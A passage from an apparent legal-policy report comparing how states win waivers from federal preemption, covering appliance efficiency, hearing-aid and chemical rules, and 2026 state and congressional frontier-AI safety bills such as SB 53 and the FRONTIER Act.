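The court noted that under California's regulations, the limits would take effect only when a federal waiver did. The department could have asked whether the state's analysis would still hold if the rule started a little later, but did not. A state cannot know when the department will rule on its request, so it cannot match its evidence exactly to the eventual start date.

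The department's complaint about missing data also failed. The department's notice inviting comments had directed readers to the website that held the commission's records. Those records included a study for the utility PG&E with the cost analysis that the department claimed did not exist. The quality of that evidence was a separate question, which the department had not evaluated.

The department looked at which top-loaders were on sale in 2006, but the statute required it to consider what was likely to happen under the rule. Manufacturers needed an improvement of about 5 percent by 2010. The department could have used its expertise to conclude that they would fail, but it included no such analysis in its decision and ignored PG&E's testimony that they would probably succeed.

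California asked the court to order the waiver. The judges declined because too many factual questions remained, and they sent the petition back to the department. The ruling required the department only to consider the state's evidence properly. Even if the department had granted the waiver the next day, the three-year wait would have delayed the rule until late October 2012, ten years after the legislature asked for it.

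California's limits seem never to have taken effect, though Legal Planet's *A red-letter day for washing machines* (2009) predicted that they probably would, several years late. The Department of Energy's *State Petitions* page, archived in October 2012, lists no decision on the petition after the court's ruling.

Federal regulation superseded the request. Congress set a national water limit for washers. In May 2012 the department issued a rule with the limits that apply to machines made since January 2018, according to the Department of Energy (2024). In 2025 California was copying the federal washer standard into its own regulations. The California Energy Commission (2025) explained that, because of preemption, federal standards already applied in the state even if its regulations were out of date.

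The national limit may not last. In 2025 the department proposed returning to the older, weaker limits Congress had set, one of 17 such proposals it issued on the same day. The Appliance Standards Awareness Project, which campaigns for efficiency rules, argued that the change would be unlawful and would undermine manufacturers' investments. If the department weakens the standard, California would need the waiver it failed to get in 2006 to keep enforcing the stricter version it copied, because a federal standard would still exist.

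### Massachusetts and its furnaces

In October 2009 Massachusetts asked to require that new gas furnaces turn at least 90 percent of their fuel into useful heat over a season, when the federal minimum was 78 percent. The Obama administration refused a year later, in the Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program for Consumer Products* (2010). Legal Planet blamed the washer refusal on the Bush administration's hostility to state environmental rules, but that cannot explain the Massachusetts refusal.

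The department had earlier suggested that cold states "would seem to have the best prospects" of a furnace waiver. Massachusetts was 38 percent colder than the national average in 2008, by the usual measure of heating demand. But its households with gas service used only 7 percent more gas than the average. The department attributed this partly to energy efficiency, which had made the state's need look ordinary. Massachusetts also cited its high gas prices. The department replied that the wholesale price was only 3 percent above average, so taxes and other charges probably explained much of what households paid.

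Massachusetts also argued that its climate laws required it to cut energy use. The department answered that any state could pass such laws and then call its situation unusual. That reading of "unusual" is sensible, but it means a state cannot qualify just because its voters want more protection than the rest of the country does.

The industry failed to prove harm here too. About 80 percent of the gas furnaces shipped to Massachusetts already met the 90 percent standard, so the department thought harm to manufacturers was unlikely.

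The department also preferred to regulate furnaces through a federal rule. Manufacturers and efficiency groups had agreed to recommend a 90 percent standard for all northern states from May 2013, five months before a waiver could take effect. The department concluded that a waiver would add little. A pending federal rule is not among the listed grounds for refusing a waiver, though it could count as an alternative to the state's rule.

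The department adopted the northern standard, the federal rule that had led to Massachusetts losing its waiver, and gas utilities challenged it in court. Massachusetts, New York and the California Energy Commission defended the standard in a brief in *American Public Gas Assn v. DOE* (2012). The case ended in a court-adopted settlement that required the department to redo the standard, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy Efficiency* (2014).

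### Why states rarely ask

When the department refused California's petition, it said the petition was the first since the 1987 amendments. The 2010 decision mentions no other earlier request, and the archived list contains only California and Massachusetts. So two states applied in the first 25 years of the stricter test, and neither succeeded. The list does not rule out a grant after October 2012, but there is no sign of one.

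A state has little reason to seek a waiver. It must pay for a detailed study of its own rule and of every plausible alternative, then wait years for a benefit that a new federal standard may make redundant. Most stricter state rules that survive under the statute do so because Congress exempted them by name. These include California's standards for the spray valves that restaurants use to rinse dishes, and the limits on washroom faucets that New York and Georgia adopted before October 1992.

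Klass (2019), a law professor, proposed changes to this system, including standards shared by several states and wider use of sunset provisions. The statute already has a similar provision for metal halide lamp fixtures, a type of commercial lighting. If the department missed its deadline for a national rule by more than 180 days, California could enforce its own rule without applying for a waiver. Under the ordinary procedure, by contrast, delay keeps the state's rule out of force.

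## Medical devices and toxic chemicals: exemptions by rule and by default

States have had much more success winning exemptions for medical devices than for appliances. In the 1980s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let fifteen states and the District of Columbia keep at least one hearing-aid rule that federal law would otherwise have overridden. None of those exemptions survives, because in 2022 FDA rewrote the federal rules that had made them necessary. Under the main federal law on toxic chemicals, a state automatically gets certain exemptions if EPA takes too long to decide on its application.

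### The device ceiling and its exemption

Congress gave FDA broad power over medical devices in 1976, partly in response to the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive that about two million American women had used before its dangers became known. A provision of the same law, *State and local requirements respecting devices* (21 U.S.C. § 360k), bars states and cities from imposing a requirement on a device that is "different from, or in addition to" a federal one. The ban covers requirements about safety or effectiveness, and about anything else the federal requirement deals with.

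FDA interprets this ceiling narrowly. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions from Federal Preemption of State and Local Medical Device Requirements*, it blocks a state rule only where a specific federal requirement exists for that device. (The appliance ceiling, by contrast, blocked state limits on washers' water use even when there was no federal limit.) States can also still enforce general laws such as electrical codes, license the people who sell devices, and set specifications in contracts for devices they buy.

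FDA may exempt a state rule if the rule is more stringent than the federal requirement, or if "compelling local conditions" require it and a company can follow it without breaking federal law. Almost any rule worth applying for meets the first condition, so a state does not have to prove that its residents' problems are unusual, as Massachusetts failed to do for its furnace rule.

The statute says FDA "may" grant an exemption, so the agency can refuse a state that meets the test. The House committee tried to give federal officials the same power over California's car rules in 1967. The statute also sets no deadline. In 1978 FDA added its own condition, which requires the Commissioner to refuse any exemption that does not serve "the best interest of public health", taking into account how far the state's rule might hamper interstate trade. In practice this condition mattered more than the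 two grounds in the statute.

A state can apply for an exemption only for a rule it has already adopted in final form. FDA publishes a proposed regulation that grants or refuses the exemption, gives people a chance to request an oral hearing, and then issues a final regulation.

### Massachusetts asks for stricter hearing tests

FDA issued its first rules on selling hearing aids in February 1977. It thought the main danger was that someone with a treatable condition would buy a hearing aid instead of getting treatment, so it required buyers to see a physician first. Adults could waive the visit after being told that FDA considered seeing a physician to be in their best health interest.

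Massachusetts passed a stricter law in January 1978. Adults could skip seeing a physician only for religious reasons, and every buyer also needed a hearing test from a physician or an audiologist. The state applied for an exemption in June. FDA proposed to refuse most of the request in April 1979 and did so in October 1980, 28 months after the application.

FDA exempted only the hearing test requirement for children under 18, reasoning that audiologists could help with a child's language and schooling. For adults, it saw no evidence that only physicians and audiologists could measure hearing loss. It also thought that requiring a test could raise the cost of a hearing aid without assurance that the aid would help.

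Massachusetts had a better argument when it said that dealers were widely abusing the waiver. FDA surveyed state officials about this. Of the 39 states that replied, only Massachusetts reported major problems, and it supplied no documents to support the claim.

The state sued, arguing that Congress had made stringency the test and that FDA had replaced it with its own idea of public health. The federal appeals court in Boston upheld the refusal in *Com. of Mass. v. Hayes* (1982). Chief Judge Coffin's opinion relied on the word "may" and accepted that a state has to justify any requirement beyond the federal ones, so FDA did not have to show that the Massachusetts rules would do harm. The D.C. Circuit had placed the burden the other way three years earlier, in its ruling on California's car waiver. Placing the burden on the state probably mattered as much to the result as the word "may". FDA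 itself had described the evidence on cost as "conflicting and inconclusive", and it had relied partly on strict licensing of hearing-aid dealers, which Massachusetts did not have.

Massachusetts complained that the public-health condition amounted to whatever FDA had already decided to require nationally. That fairly described how FDA had handled the application, since the agency mostly repeated its reasons for rejecting the same ideas in 1977. Coffin found this acceptable where a state offered no new evidence, and noted that FDA had granted exemptions to several other states.

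### What FDA allowed

FDA's other decisions give him some support. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Listing of Specific State and Local Exemptions*, as it stood before 2022, covers 22 jurisdictions. FDA refused six outright. The list shows only exemptions for Connecticut and New Mexico, and a mixture of exemptions and refusals for the other fourteen. Hawaii, for example, could require a medical examination for children aged ten or under but could not stop adults from waiving one for personal reasons.

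FDA also attached conditions to exemptions. It required ten jurisdictions to use the federal definition of a "used hearing aid" when enforcing their exempted rules, so a company selling across state lines had only one definition to learn.

Sixteen of the 22 attempts succeeded, compared with neither of the two for appliances. The looser statutory test explains part of the difference, but the state rules were also easier to accommodate. Many applied to the sale, such as those requiring a hearing test for a child or specifying what a dealer had to tell a customer, so a manufacturer could sell the same hearing aid in every state. California's washer limits would have required redesigned machines.

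FDA used the same power for tobacco while it was regulating cigarettes as devices. Its *Exemption From Preemption of State and Local Cigarette and Smokeless Tobacco Requirements* (1997) let Alabama, Alaska and Utah keep some of their own restrictions. Three years later, in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson*, the Supreme Court held that FDA had no authority over tobacco under that law. The decision ended FDA's tobacco rules, so the three states no longer needed exemptions from them.

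### The exemptions disappear in 2022

On paper, a device exemption is better protected than California's car waiver. It lasts until FDA revokes it for a reason listed in FDA's regulations, such as a new federal requirement that serves the same purpose, a change in the facts behind the exemption, or a finding that the exemption no longer serves public health. FDA must also follow the same public procedure it used to grant the exemption. These rules do not protect a state when FDA or Congress changes the federal requirement that the exemption refers to.

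In 2017 Congress told FDA to create a category of hearing aids that adults with mild to moderate hearing loss could buy over the counter. Only about a fifth of the people who could benefit from a hearing aid were seeking help, and cost was one of the reasons. Congress also wrote a separate preemption provision for the new category. It bars states from enforcing any rule specifically about hearing products that differs from the federal rules and would "restrict or interfere with" the sale or use of over-the-counter aids. The provision has no exemption procedure. When commenters asked FDA to consider exemptions anyway, FDA replied that it had no power to grant them.

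FDA's *Medical Devices; Ear, Nose, and Throat Devices; Establishing Over-the-Counter Hearing Aids* (2022) repealed the 1977 conditions of sale, rewrote the labeling rules and deleted every hearing-aid decision from the list. FDA Law Blog's *Papa Can You Hear Me?* reports that 41 state attorneys general had commented on preemption beforehand, and an association of attorneys general had warned that removing nearly all the exemptions granted since 1980 would cause confusion and needless lawsuits.

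FDA answered that deleting an exemption does not by itself block the state law, and the effect depends on the product. For over-the-counter aids, the 2017 ceiling applies and the old exemptions have no effect. For prescription aids, which include all those for children, a state rule that once conflicted with the federal conditions of sale no longer conflicts with any federal requirement, so it needs no exemption. Massachusetts can therefore probably still require its hearing test for children. But FDA replaced the old federal labeling requirements with new ones, so a state with a different labeling rule may have to apply for an exemption again.

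In 1980 FDA refused to exempt a Rhode Island law requiring a physician's certificate before anyone could buy a hearing aid. In 2022 the state's own health department asked FDA to keep that refusal in force, because the certificate added cost and delay for patients. FDA declined. The federal conditions of sale had been repealed, so the refusal no longer had any effect, and the certificate law was valid again for prescription aids. Rhode Island thus got part of its rule back without applying for it, apparently against its health department's wishes.

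Consumers may well have gained from the change overall. FDA estimated average benefits of about $63 million a year, some of them for people whom state rules had kept from buying cheaper hearing aids online. But the states had no say in when their exemptions would end. As of June 2026, the list contained only two refusals, both of requests from California and neither about hearing aids.

Federal AI rules would probably change more often than the hearing-aid rules, which lasted 45 years. If an agency replaced its audit requirement every two or three years, a state with a waiver might have to reapply each time, unless the statute carried the waiver over to the new requirement.

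### When federal action blocks a state chemical rule

The Toxic Substances Control Act, also from 1976, lets EPA restrict chemicals in commerce. Congress overhauled it in 2016. Michal Freedhoff, who helped negotiate the changes, later recalled that chemical manufacturers supported them largely because they wanted a stronger federal programme in place of a patchwork of state laws. The Act's rules on state law are in section 18 (15 U.S.C. § 2617).

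EPA examines existing chemicals one at a time, and a state's freedom to restrict a chemical changes as the review proceeds:

1. Until EPA defines the scope of its risk evaluation, meaning the hazards and uses that it will examine, the state may act.

2. Once EPA has defined the scope for a high-priority chemical, no state may create a new restriction on the hazards and uses within it. EPA calls this a "pause". It ends when EPA publishes the evaluation or when the deadline for the evaluation passes, whichever comes first. The Act allows EPA three years for an evaluation, plus a possible six-month extension. Restrictions that a state adopted before the pause stay in force.

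3. After the evaluation, the state may act again until EPA takes final action.

4. When EPA determines that the chemical poses no unreasonable risk, or when a federal rule restricting it takes effect, states may neither adopt nor go on enforcing their own restrictions on the hazards and uses that the federal action covers.

Section 18 also stops states from demanding information that would duplicate federal testing, and from requiring notice of a new use when EPA already requires it. But Congress made some large exceptions. A state may keep any restriction imposed before 22 April 2016, and it may take new action under any law that was in effect on 31 August 2003. It may require companies to report information that no federal law requires. It may also copy a federal restriction exactly and enforce it, if its penalties are no heavier than the federal ones.

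### The waiver EPA may grant and the waiver it must grant

A state that wants to exceed a final federal decision needs the optional waiver, which EPA "may" grant if four conditions hold. Compelling conditions must justify the waiver to protect health or the environment. The state's rule must not unduly burden interstate commerce, and complying with it must not break federal law. The rule must also, in the Administrator's judgment, address a risk identified using the best available science, sound studies and the weight of the evidence.

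That last condition is hard for a state to meet if EPA has just found the chemical safe, because the Administrator would have to accept that the state had good science for a danger that EPA's own evaluation had rejected. Massachusetts made much the same complaint about hearing aids.

Congress required EPA to waive the pause for a state that qualifies in either of two ways. One is to show that the state's rule would not unduly burden interstate commerce or cause a violation of federal law, and that its concern about the chemical has a basis in peer-reviewed science. The state does not have to prove that its science is better than anyone else's.

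The other way depends only on dates, so an Administrator who dislikes the state's rule has almost nothing to dispute. The state qualifies if it had enacted a statute or proposed an administrative rule within 18 months after EPA began deciding whether the chemical was a priority, or by the day EPA published the scope of its evaluation, whichever came first. Since the pause does not affect laws enacted before it began, this mainly helps a state agency that had proposed a rule but not finished it.

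| | Optional waiver | Required waiver |
|---|---|---|
| What it lifts | The ceiling after final federal action | The pause during a risk evaluation |
| Time to decide | 180 days | 110 days |
| If EPA misses the deadline | The Act gives no answer | Approval is automatic, 10 days after the deadline |
| How long it lasts | No end date in the Act, but EPA may attach conditions | Until EPA publishes the risk evaluation |

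Publication of the evaluation ends both the required waiver and the pause, so the state no longer needs the waiver. The state's rule can stay in force until EPA takes final action, after which the state needs the optional waiver.

### When silence means yes

Suppose a state applies for a required waiver on 1 March. EPA has until 19 June to decide. If it has not decided by then, the application is automatically approved and the waiver takes effect on 29 June. No one can comment on that approval or challenge it in court.

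Here the state's rule takes effect if EPA misses its deadline, whereas under the appliance law the rule would stay out of force if the Department of Energy missed its deadline. The state therefore does not need to sue to get an answer. A company that opposes the rule wants EPA to decide on time, and an administration that opposes it has to find the staff to write a refusal.

Automatic approval may also be harder for Congress to cancel. Under the Act, EPA grants an optional waiver "by rule", as FDA does a device exemption, and Congress can cancel rules under the Congressional Review Act. When a waiver is approved because EPA missed a deadline, EPA has issued nothing to send to Congress, and under section 18 the approval is not a final agency action. No court appears to have considered this question.

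The protection against delay doesn't stop EPA from refusing a waiver, even on the 109th day. If it refuses, the state has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the decision. Section 18 also forbids the Administrator to delegate the decision, so career officials can't handle these waivers routinely. For years, a few career officials handled most of California's car waivers that way, without much controversy.

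Automatic approval can also harm companies. A poorly supported state rule could take effect because EPA was short of staff, and companies could not ask a court to undo the approval. Congress limited this harm by making the required waiver temporary. It did not provide automatic approval for the optional waiver, which can last much longer. If EPA has not decided on an optional waiver after a year, the state's remedy is to ask a court to order a decision.

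### Whether states have used the chemical waivers

It is unclear whether any state has applied for either kind of waiver. EWG, a group that campaigns for stricter chemical rules, says in *How a new House bill could gut state protections from harmful chemicals* that waivers may be difficult to obtain, but it gives no example of an application.

States may not have needed many exemptions. Bloomberg Law's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026) reported in May that EPA had missed a deadline, which left states free to regulate more than a dozen chemicals. The pause on state rules ends when EPA's deadline for evaluating a chemical passes, so a state can wait for EPA to be late. Few states had written comparable rules for those chemicals, though, and the missed deadline is of little use to a state that has no rule ready.

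The deadline also did not make EPA finish its work. Freedhoff, now an adviser at Holland & Knight, told Bloomberg Law that the preemption provisions had not failed. She blamed poor execution of the law, especially a lack of funding. The same could happen with AI. Automatic approval would protect a state from an understaffed agency, but the country would still lack the federal decision that was supposed to make a single standard acceptable.

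### The 2026 House draft

In January 2026 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee released a draft bill to amend the Act, and a Senate draft followed in February. Congress had a reason to revisit the law because EPA's authority to collect fees from chemical companies was due to expire on 30 September. Arnold & Porter's *The Chemical Compound* (2026) describes the two drafts as significantly different, though both would speed up EPA's review of some new chemicals.

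According to EWG, the House draft leaves the preemption rules as they are but changes the federal decisions that trigger them. Under the draft, EPA could restrict a chemical only if harm was "more likely than not", would have to give more weight to industry's costs, and would have less power to demand safety data. EWG expects EPA to find more chemicals safe as a result, and each such finding would block state restrictions on the same uses. EWG gives New York's ban on formaldehyde in children's products as one example. EPA found in January 2025 that formaldehyde posed an unreasonable risk, but in December it adopted a method that nearly doubles the amount it considers safe to inhale.

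The concern is reasonable, since a weak federal finding displaces state law as completely as a strong one. But some of EWG's examples overstate the risk. In one hypothetical, EPA evaluates only some PFAS, a family of thousands of long-lasting "forever chemicals", and states then lose their bans on PFAS in textiles. Section 18 blocks state restrictions only for the chemicals, hazards and uses that the federal action covers, so the bans would still apply to every PFAS that EPA had not evaluated.

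If EPA found more chemicals safe, states would have to rely on the optional waiver, which has a scientific test and is not approved automatically. But the draft's prospects are poor. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* found both chambers still working on drafts in mid-2026. Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, reports that the November elections gave Democrats control of the House and Senate.

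## Frontier AI laws and bills in 2026

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed specifically at frontier developers. If Congress set a federal ceiling, a waiver could keep these laws in force. Members of the House published several plans for federal rules in 2026, and a group of senators negotiated another. The FRONTIER Act, the most developed of these plans, would override much of what the three states require and has no waiver for states. The sponsors of the other House plans do not mention a waiver in their accounts of them.

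### What the three states require

California's law, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Catastrophic risks are events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Every company the law covers must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. The law also protects employees who disclose serious dangers.

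New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. After it became law, the legislature amended it to follow California's law closely. California gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, while New York gives them 72 hours. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, while New York's can seek $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones.

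New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules under the law. In California, the duties mostly stay the same until the legislature changes them. New York can therefore adapt faster, but developers there have to keep track of the office's rules as well as the statute.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, is the only one of the three laws to require third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It is the closest real counterpart to the hypothetical audit rule in the first section. Without an audit, a state may not learn that a company has ignored its published plan until an employee reports it or something goes wrong. Virginia has passed a law on independent organizations that would check AI developers, but the law imposes no requirements.

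### When a state accepts a federal rule instead

All three laws let a developer comply with an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's. This is the reverse of a waiver, because the state decides whether a federal rule is good enough to replace its own.

California's clause works as follows:

1. The Office of Emergency Services adopts a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal document must deal with catastrophic risk, and its incident-reporting standards must be at least roughly as strict as California's. It does not have to send any reports to California.

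2. A developer tells the office that it intends to comply by following the designated federal standard.

3. From then on, a developer that meets the federal standard also satisfies California's incident-reporting rules. If it falls short of the federal standard, it has broken California's law and the state can seek a penalty.

4. If the federal standard no longer qualifies, the office must revoke the designation, and the developer goes back to reporting under California's own rules.

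Because the clause extends to guidance documents, even a voluntary federal standard could become binding on a developer that chose this route. If the California office never acts, the state's rule stays in force. Under most of the waiver laws, delay has the opposite effect. California's car rules, for example, remain blocked until EPA decides. If a new president weakened the federal standard, the state's reporting duties would also return.

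California's clause covers only incident reporting, so a developer would still have to publish a safety plan under state law even if Congress required an identical one. New York and Illinois have clauses based on the same principle. In Illinois, a developer would care most about whether the clause covered the audit, since hiring an auditor costs far more than filing a report.

The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules would probably pass California's test. They set a 72-hour deadline for most incidents and cover any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. California requires a report of such a theft only if it leads to death or injury. But these clauses do not protect a state from preemption. If Congress preempted all of California's reporting rules, the state would have no reporting duty left to replace with the federal one.

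### The June draft and its three-year ceiling

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft would have preempted state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). It would also have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small body in the Commerce Department, a basis in statute and $100 million a year.

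The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) sorts state laws into those the draft would federalize, preempt or preserve. The draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws by making their main duties national and letting state attorneys general help enforce them. It would preserve state laws on what happens once a model is deployed and general laws on subjects such as civil rights and privacy. People could still bring product-liability claims.

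Two other California laws would have fared worse under the draft. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the draft would have ended that duty for all but frontier developers. The other requires large AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video. The draft would have replaced part of that law with voluntary standards, so states could not have set stricter rules on that subject even though no federal rule on it would have been binding.

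In discussing shared enforcement, the office compared this plan to the Clean Air Act as an example of "cooperative federalism". State attorneys general could have sued over violations of the federal standard, but the office described no way for a state to apply to exceed it. The office intended the three-year limit to make Congress revisit the subject.

DLA Piper noted that the federal transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years. If Congress had done nothing by then, the states could have resumed enforcing their own laws. Like a waiver, the expiry date would have allowed stricter state rules, but it would have done so for every state at once, without a federal official having to judge any state's rule. Before that date, no state could have enforced a stricter rule on model development, even if its regulators had found a serious gap in the federal one.

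The draft drew criticism from people who wanted a federal safety law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it would preempt state laws so broadly. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), one safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

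### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Seven weeks later Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925 and its date as 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each higher tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

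| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over the past three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire an outside auditor each year; register with the Commerce Department |
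| Very large | Over the past three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed organization to assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

The yearly audit checks whether a company has followed its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass. The assessment in the top tier evaluates whether the plan and the company's other precautions are adequate. The organization that conducts it has access to unredacted records and must report at least every six months. Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks.

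Under that test, someone who expects enormous benefits from a model could accept a fairly high chance of disaster. The bill's preemption clause would stop a state that thought this reckless from making a developer hire an assessor who applied a stricter test.

Developers could face penalties of up to $1 million for each day violations continued. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order after making a new finding.

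The federal duties match or exceed California's on several points. The federal deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, and California requires neither the audit nor the assessment. So the bill would set a fairly high ceiling, at least at first. But an Under Secretary of Commerce would write the minimum requirements for safety plans and review them every year, and a later administration could relax those requirements without Congress while the ban on stricter state rules stayed in force.

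### What section 9 would block

Section 9 of the bill bars states and cities from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- what a developer discloses about catastrophic risks, including its safety practices and test results;
- outside audits and other checks on how it manages those risks, including any requirement to get approval before training or releasing a model;
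- reports to government about safety and security incidents.

A "new" duty could be one that a state creates after the federal law passes, in which case the three existing state laws would survive, or it could be any duty beyond the federal ones, whenever the state created it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office supports the second reading, because it names the three state laws as the clause's targets. Section 9's wording also supports it. The section forbids states to "enforce" such duties as well as to adopt them, and a ban on enforcement would do little if it covered only laws that states were already barred from adopting. But the summary is not part of the statute, and a state could reasonably argue that Congress should have left out "new" if it meant to displace existing laws.

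The ceiling also covers more companies than the federal duties do, because section 9 applies to anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, not only to frontier developers. For example, a company that has trained a frontier model, has annual revenue of $600 million and has spent $900 million on AI development over three years is a large developer in California and must publish a safety plan there. Its spending is $100 million below the federal bill's second tier, so the bill would not require a plan, and section 9 would stop California from requiring one. The federal test would cover some companies that California's does not, such as a heavily funded laboratory with little revenue, but states could not require plans from the companies the federal test misses.

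Those gaps could grow because the bill lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learned to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the federal duties would not apply to it until Congress amended the law. A state could not require a safety plan or an audit in the meantime. The appliance law created the same kind of gap for washing machines' water use.

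Another gap would arise because Section 9 has no delayed start. On its most natural reading, it would displace state duties on the day the bill became law. Large developers would then have up to a year to publish their first federal safety plan and hire their first auditor, so for some months a developer might have no legal duty to publish or follow a safety plan. The assessments would start even later, because the department must first write the licensing rules and approve an organization to carry them out. Under the chemicals law, by contrast, a state's existing restriction usually stays in force until the federal rule takes effect.

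States could still protect children from harmful uses of AI and decide what AI systems their own agencies buy and use. They could also regulate the businesses and people who use a model, as long as they put no duties on its developer concerning how it is trained, tested or released. The employee protections in California's law probably fall outside the three areas of disclosures, audits and incident reports. A direct state order to stop offering a particular dangerous model arguably does too. A developer would answer that such an order conflicts with the Commerce Secretary's emergency power, and a court might agree. The bill makes that power the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but that provision does not mention state officials.

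The July bill's preemption is narrower than the June draft's, which covered model development in general. California's training-data law, for example, would probably survive because it is not about catastrophic risk. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on auditing AI companies, praised the "narrower preemption" in a statement that Capitol Releases collected. But the July bill sets no end date, while the June draft's preemption would have lasted three years.

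### State attorneys general as enforcers

Under the FRONTIER Act, a state attorney general could opt in to receive the incident reports that developers send to the federal government, and could then sue a developer for breaking the federal reporting and transparency rules. A state whose legislature was preempted could therefore still act if the federal government ignored a violation.

The federal attorney general could block or pause a state's suit by filing his own, though. If he sued first, no state could sue the same developer over the same violation while his case continued. If a state had sued first, his suit would pause the state's. The state could resume only if a court dismissed his case without a binding decision on the merits, so a lenient federal settlement might end the state's case permanently.

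Shared enforcement also cannot replace a waiver, because it lets a state make sure that a developer carries out a required audit but not require a second one, as the state could with a waiver.

### Two outlines that would set a floor

On 19 November 2026 Trahan published an outline of changes to the FRONTIER Act that would let states keep stronger standards. On the same day Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of a separate bill, the SAFE AI Act. That bill would require safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers, and would create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

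Rep. Sara Jacobs called the plan "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, a Republican, said it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Her support matters because most of the push for preemption has come from Republicans in Washington. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

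With a federal floor, Illinois could keep its audits and New York could write further rules without federal permission. California's 15-day deadline would matter less because a 72-hour federal deadline would also apply. Developers might have to send similar reports to several governments, but the states' equivalence clauses could reduce the duplication. California, for instance, could designate the federal reporting rules as equivalent and let developers file only once.

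Even with these clauses, it would still be hard to decide which of two different audit rules is stronger. Neither outline is a finished bill, and the answer will depend on the wording.

The House proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Stage | Effect on stricter state rules |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Ceiling on rules about developing models, for three years |
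| FRONTIER Act | Introduced bill, July 2026 | Ceiling in three areas, with no end date; states remain free outside them |
| Trahan's changes to the FRONTIER Act | Outline, November 2026 | Floor |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline, November 2026 | Floor |

The first two proposals fall between a floor and a complete ceiling. Each leaves states substantial authority over how people use AI but sets a ceiling on state safety rules for frontier models. A waiver would have a purpose only under these two proposals.

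### The Senate talks and the new Congress

Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz have been negotiating an AI bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cited a Reuters report that negotiators wanted AI companies to owe the public a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models. In return, it would override state AI laws.

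The bargain resembles the one Congress made over food labels. A federal power to block a model before release would go well beyond anything in the three state laws. But a duty of care is a general standard, and its meaning would depend on later decisions by regulators or courts. A state would give up a specific duty, such as a yearly audit, for a broader one whose strength nobody could yet judge.

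Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). After this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters of the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce it, and they can use the July text, Trahan's version or something new.

Democrats will control both chambers by then. Obernolte will be in the minority, and Trahan's party will run the House committees and decide which bills get a vote. That makes the House more likely to start from a federal minimum that states can exceed. Cruz will no longer chair his committee and Thune will no longer set the Senate's schedule, so the Senate draft may lose its override of state laws or be dropped.

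Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a June split between Democrats who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation. A leading House Democrat had undercut the draft that Trahan negotiated. Representative Ted Lieu of California was on a separate panel preparing AI policies for a Democratic majority.

Any bill will also need Republican votes to pass the Senate, and President Trump can veto it. In December 2025 he asked for a single national standard, which is hard to reconcile with a floor that fifty states can exceed. His administration has since become more concerned about the risks of AI. Bullock traces the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its unprecedented cyber capabilities. Axios reported that Trump signed an order on AI safety and cybersecurity shortly before the June draft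 came out. But the administration could take these risks more seriously and still want only the federal government to regulate them.

If neither side compromises, the three state laws will remain in force. Democrats who want strong state rules would prefer that outcome more than developers who want a single standard, so the developers and their allies probably have more reason to offer concessions.

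### Where a waiver would fit in section 9

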